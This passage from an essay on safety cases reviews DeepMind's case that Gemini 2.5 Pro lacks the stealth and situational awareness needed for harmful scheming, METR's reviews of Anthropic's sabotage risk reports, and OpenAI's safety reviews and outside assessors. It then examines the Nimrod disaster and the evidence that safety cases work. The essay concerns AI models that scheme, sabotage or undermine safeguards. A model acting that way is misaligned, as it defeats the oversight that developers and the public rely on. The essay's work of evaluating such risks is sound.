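The reviewers weighed the evidence using the idea behind confirmation measures, but reported their judgements in words because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
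| Current models do not reliably show the situational awareness that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| They lack the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Failing all nine is therefore not much stronger evidence that a model lacks situational awareness than failing one or two. A model that understood its situation could also fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss any awareness that built up over several. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim.

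The support for Claim 1 was even weaker. DeepMind's diagram cites "expert consensus" that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers read the two sources for this and found that one also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness. The diagram also cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

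The reviewers offered two counterexamples to that claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. The Knight Capital losses are below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim as worded, but it was an accident, so it would not refute a claim limited to deliberate sabotage. It is therefore a better argument for narrowing DeepMind's wording than for rejecting its view of scheming.

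### Was the case meant to support a decision?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. The model's documentation cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), DeepMind says it evaluated the model for deceptive alignment and that an internal council reviews test results and informs release decisions. This shows that testing played a part in release decisions, but not whether anyone relied on the safety case.

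How serious these faults are depends on whether the document is judged as research or as grounds for deployment. A vague definition of severe harm is a minor weakness in a research paper that introduces new tests, but nobody should deploy a potentially dangerous system on the basis of such a definition. Barrett and colleagues applied the stricter deployment standard and acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

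They also argued that testing a model's behaviour from outside can never provide enough assurance by itself for such a critical deployment. If they are right, DeepMind would also have needed evidence about its own organisation, such as how it tracks model versions and who can stop a deployment.

### Which faults needed knowledge of AI?

Some of these faults are visible in the diagram. Others became apparent only when somebody who understood language models read the tests.

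| Fault | Could a check of the diagram find it? | What a person would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "Y" left in the top claim | Yes | Fill them in |
| No side claims, or no explanation of the evidence | Yes | Write them and judge whether they are true |
| Either-or step | Yes | Work out whether one missing ability is enough |
| Open defeaters | Only those already recorded | Look for more |
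| Undefined terms | Partly, with a word list or a language model | Choose a threshold that suits the decision |
| Top claim broader than the text | No | Compare the diagram with the paper |
| Weak support from cited sources | No | Read the sources |
| No system model | A checklist could find it | Know which parts of an AI system affect its abilities |
| Nine similar tests | No | Read the tests and understand what they measure |

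A careful reader with no knowledge of AI could have found most of the faults in the wording and structure. DeepMind could repair many of these faults without running another test, but that would not make the tests more relevant to deployment. The findings about the nine similar tests and the untested parts of the system reduce confidence in the conclusion the most, and making them required knowledge of how people build and use language models.

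It is also unclear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The team's notes from their first reading already contained many of the later findings in outline, and members with more experience of AI, testing and safety had noticed more. The whole team had studied the method the week before, so it may have helped even at that stage. During the structured review, the team also failed to develop some of their early doubts, including the objection that a model may be partly able to scheme. Researchers could measure the method's contribution by giving a second team the same case and the same amount of time, but having them work without the method.

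### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with much more access. These reports have the same purpose as a safety case.

The first, from summer 2025, concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic planned to remove before publication. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

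In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again in unredacted form. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's redactions, whether the information was adequate and how rigorous the analysis was. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim might still be true, since the conclusion is about the argument for it.

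METR (2026) published this review in two versions and advised readers to use the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. In the updated version, METR accounts for changes it expected Anthropic to make and still finds the support inadequate. Publishing both versions is good practice because outsiders can tell which problems the developer found itself and what it changed in response to criticism.

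Outside review is not automatic. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI introduced safety cases after its AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 29 September it published guidelines in which it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They call for dissenting views, an account of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist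 (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

By November, OpenAI had extended its process to deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, which are research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. These include isolated computers, monitoring, and training the model to behave well. The argument differs from DeepMind's because OpenAI has to show that the protections work together rather than that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Each case therefore needs to describe the whole system and define "sufficient".

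Most of the formal review is internal. OpenAI may take its decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group is made up of the company's leaders, and senior management can reject its advice.

On 16 November, OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessments also support OpenAI's commitments under a White House agreement. Transluce will receive safety case documentation and examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it could discover a problem like the similarity of DeepMind's nine tests. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Transluce's first assessment lasts only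 six weeks and that it can't publish results about models OpenAI keeps for internal use.

Apollo has more time, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to undermine safeguards and that they haven't tried to do so during internal use. It plans to publish two reports that also list the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

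Critics consider this access too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The restrictions matter because employees may know about unfavourable evidence that the safety case omits.

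| | DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company argues or assesses | Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned | The risks from sabotage and automated research are very low | Protections are sufficient for the model at each stage |
| Outside reviewers | Barrett and colleagues, using public documents | METR, with access to confidential material | Four organisations, each with an agreed scope |
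| What the public can read | The argument, the tests and the review | Risk reports, with some redactions, and METR's reviews | Descriptions of the process, with assessors' reports to follow |

Barrett and colleagues suggest combining publication with deeper access. The developer would publish the argument, its assumptions and as much of the evidence as possible. If it had to withhold some evidence, it would state that the evidence exists, explain which claim depends on it, and show it to trusted reviewers. Anyone could then check the reasoning and see which steps they had to take on trust.

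## Do structured safety cases lead to safer decisions?

A safety case is worth producing if people make safer decisions with it than they would without it. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, about a year and a half after that safety case was completed, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

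### What the Nimrod safety case got wrong

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The fire probably started when fuel overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and leaked into a bay containing a very hot air pipe. The table compares the safety case with the real aircraft. It draws on *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on safety cases for aircraft.

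| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | A system detects and suppresses fires | The bay had no such system |
| Use of the hot pipe | Only while the engines start | Routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation | It keeps the pipe's surface cooler | It had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About one a fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006 |

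The writers also overlooked the valve from which the fuel probably escaped, although fuel had come out of it during earlier refuelling.

They did list a fire from the hot pipe, as hazard H73, but nobody assessed it properly. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the inquiry, found that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both (summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of the reports, and the ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

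A clear structure could not have exposed the false statements. A fire suppression system is a good reason to believe that a fire is under control, but a diagram can't show that the system doesn't exist. Someone had to look in the bay or ask a mechanic to find that out.

The open hazards should have been easier to find, because anyone who read the reports could have counted them. But a diagram can hide open hazards too. In a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Tim Kelly warns against supporting the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" with only a reference to the hazard log. That branch of the diagram looks finished even if 40% of the hazards in the log are open.

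Haddon-Cave was criticising military safety cases in general when he objected to consultants' oversized GSN charts. Some of these consultants might never have seen the aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that a GSN argument starts from the goal of showing that something is safe, so the desired answer can shape the reasoning. Complicated charts also give people false comfort.

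Under the review's criteria, a safety case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. Most of the criteria make a case easier to read, which would have helped with the open hazards. But a short, clear case can still contain factual errors, such as describing a fire suppression system that doesn't exist. The "home-grown" criterion was the most likely to prevent that error, because it brings in people who know the aircraft.

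### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), thinks the problem lies in the task of arguing that a system is safe. In the slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always construct such an argument, and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. If their goal is to show that the system is safe, they will focus on the evidence that supports that conclusion and interpret the rest to fit.

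The Nimrod case fits this description well. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Hobbs reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Leveson overstates the inquiry's findings when she claims in her slides that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also blamed design flaws dating from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, ignored warnings, and years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. He recommended that the ministry keep and improve safety cases.

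Leveson proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts model how the parts of a system control one another, then look for ways that control could lead to an accident, including accidents in which nothing breaks. The loss of XV230 may have been such an accident, since the valve and the hot pipe were probably both working as designed.

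Leveson reports that analysts used STPA on a new American missile defence system and found many ways it could launch a missile by accident. These findings delayed its deployment and testing by six months. This account comes from STPA's inventor and does not compare the method with a safety case, but it is an example of an analysis that changed a decision.

A search for hazards still needs an argument, because when the search ends somebody must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they need reasons to believe that the search was thorough. A developer who wants approval can also search half-heartedly. Leveson's proposal is therefore better as a way to find hazards than as a replacement for the safety case, and a team can combine the two by writing a counter-case.

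Another reply is that somebody else should correct the bias. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that British and Australian offshore regulators rigorously challenge the cases they receive. Wilkinson worked on the British scheme as a regulator, so he is not neutral. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. The reply is reasonable when the challenger does the work, but on the Nimrod, the independent adviser didn't read the reports.

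### Can misuse explain the failures?

Many defenders of safety cases say that the Nimrod accident shows only what happens when people use the method badly. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. His review concluded that if the Nimrod safety case's writers had used proper skill, care and attention, they would have found the fire risks and the accident would not have happened.

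That is believable, because the necessary facts were available. Crews knew when the hot pipe was in use, and maintainers knew how often the couplings leaked. A hot air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. But a careful list of hazards with no structured argument might also have saved the aircraft, so the accident is better evidence for careful work than for any particular way of presenting it.

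Blaming misuse can also make the method impossible to criticise, because if people infer misuse from the accident itself, no accident can count against safety cases. To test whether misuse explains the failures, researchers would have to define proper use first. For example, they could score a hundred safety cases on whether operators helped to write them, whether serious hazards were still open at approval and whether an independent reviewer had read them, then follow the systems for several years. If the systems with high scores had as many dangerous incidents as similar systems without safety cases, misuse would no longer explain the failures.

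How often people misuse the method also matters. A method that works only for exceptional teams may be worse than a less impressive one that ordinary teams can follow. Some years before the Nimrod was lost, Lord Cullen heard during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies relied on outside experts to write them, and that auditors checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice.

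Similar complaints came from the offshore industry, where *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) described safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that were of little use to the people working on an installation. The number of separate regulations governing these cases grew from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015. Thompson and Taylor are consultants who want to reform safety cases, not abolish them.

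The same faults appeared in three industries, so one careless team can't have caused them all. They seem to arise when a company needs a document to get permission to operate. But inquiries and critics concentrate on bad cases, so nobody knows what proportion of safety cases have these faults.

### What the evidence can show

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the evidence for the value of safety cases weak, even though all three are researchers at York, where GSN began. It warns of a "crisis of legitimacy" if the evidence doesn't improve. It also points out that most other safety activities have no better evidence, so the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

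In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined what it means for assurance cases to "work". They reviewed the literature and interviewed people about their experience. They identified seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make certification more efficient.

These results show what people who use assurance cases believe about them. The interviewees described their own experience, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. Habli and colleagues also consider the seven claims too broad to test. Accounts of successful large projects are also weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same projects would have gone without a safety case.

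The evidence from the offshore industry is also largely about perceptions. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of British safety cases. As Wilkinson quotes it, the review found good support for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

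Accident statistics ought to settle the matter, but each set has a serious gap.

| Comparison | Apparent result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore accidents before and after safety cases | Reportable accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade | Many other things changed after Piper Alpha |
| Offshore oil and other industries, in Leveson's 2011 paper | Some industries with safety cases had "much higher accident rates" | Wilkinson found no source for the claim |
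| North Sea data that Wilkinson cites in reply | He says they don't bear out Leveson's claim | They begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases were introduced |
| Civil aviation and industries with safety cases | Aviation has one of the best records and uses prescriptive rules | The industries differ in many other ways |

The aviation comparison comes from a 2014 mailing-list post signed "Nancy", evidently by Leveson, who asks supporters for scientific evidence that safety cases are better. Her request is fair, but aviation may suit prescriptive rules unusually well. Wilkinson makes this point about American nuclear submarines, which are similar enough for one set of detailed rules, while offshore installations vary widely in design and have many operators.

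Comparing companies within one industry would remove some of these differences but not all. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson found in 1995 that management commitment to safety was the most important factor separating organisations with high and low accident rates. Committed managers probably also produce better safety cases, so good cases and low accident rates could occur together even if the cases had no effect.

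Disasters are also too rare for researchers to learn quickly whether safety cases reduce them. Suppose researchers follow 100 sites with safety cases and 100 without for ten years. Each site without a safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and safety cases halve that risk. On average, there would be one disaster in the group without safety cases and 0.5 in the group with them. The group with safety cases would have only about a 47% chance of having fewer disasters, because both groups may well have none. Counting minor injuries instead would give more data, but Wilkinson notes that they don't correlate with major accidents.

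Habli and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the steps by which a safety case is supposed to improve safety. In their example, researchers compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents required by DO-178C. They use surveys, interviews and observation to check whether engineers better understand and control the software's contribution to hazards. They then count software-related safety events over five years.

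Whether structured safety cases lead to safer decisions may depend on the system. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to conventional wheel-braking software but might reduce accidents with software that taxis an aircraft autonomously. That seems plausible, because engineers already have well-tested rules for conventional brakes. If it is right, safety cases should be most useful for systems like the shuttle, which have fewer established rules. But the shuttle's engineers also have less experience to help them recognize when an argument is wrong.

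Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the study they propose would be expensive, and think it would be more practical to observe one safety case closely in a real company. Recent work on frontier AI has not shown whether structured safety cases lead to safer decisions. For example, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make any decisions.

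### Who writes the case, and what can it change?

The accident record can't show how much safety cases help, but the Nimrod inquiry shows several ways an organisation can make one useless. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. One conversation with a crew might have corrected the error about the hot pipe.

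Operators should therefore help to write the case, but independent review then matters more, because people who have used a system for years may also think it is "safe anyway". Haddon-Cave wanted the military regulator or the armed services to write the cases, but a regulator that writes a case can't also review it independently. *MASSC Issue 3* now gives responsibility for the argument to a senior person who is accountable for operating the aircraft, which leaves the regulator free to challenge it.

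Besides formal independence, a reviewer needs enough time to read the evidence, enough knowledge to question it, and the authority to refuse approval. QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, but it was unclear about its role and sent a badly briefed representative to the decisive meeting. Kelly warns that organisations train people to write safety cases but often neglect the skills needed to criticise them. Some of the method's value also depends on the regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists reliance on regulatory culture among the common criticisms.

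An early start gives the developer more choices. Kelly describes the "apologetic safety case", written after the design is final, in which developers justify keeping a part that doesn't quite work because changing it would cost too much. The Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years when work on its safety case began. Kelly and John McDermid advised the inquiry that trying to recreate the case that should have been written during the design is counterproductive at that stage. People starting a case that late should look for hazards that lack adequate controls. If the Nimrod team had done so, the Royal Air Force might have kept the hot pipe switched off in flight, even if it couldn't afford to redesign the aircraft.

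Finally, somebody has to act on what the authors find. The Nimrod's safety case recorded hazard H73 as open, but the aircraft continued to fly and the project team approved the work. The university could be stricter and bar the shuttle from carrying passengers while a serious hazard is open, unless a named person has accepted the risk in writing. It could also ask the developer to list every change to the design or operating limits that the safety case led to. If the list is still empty after a year, the first design may have been unusually good, but more likely nobody was using the case to look for faults.
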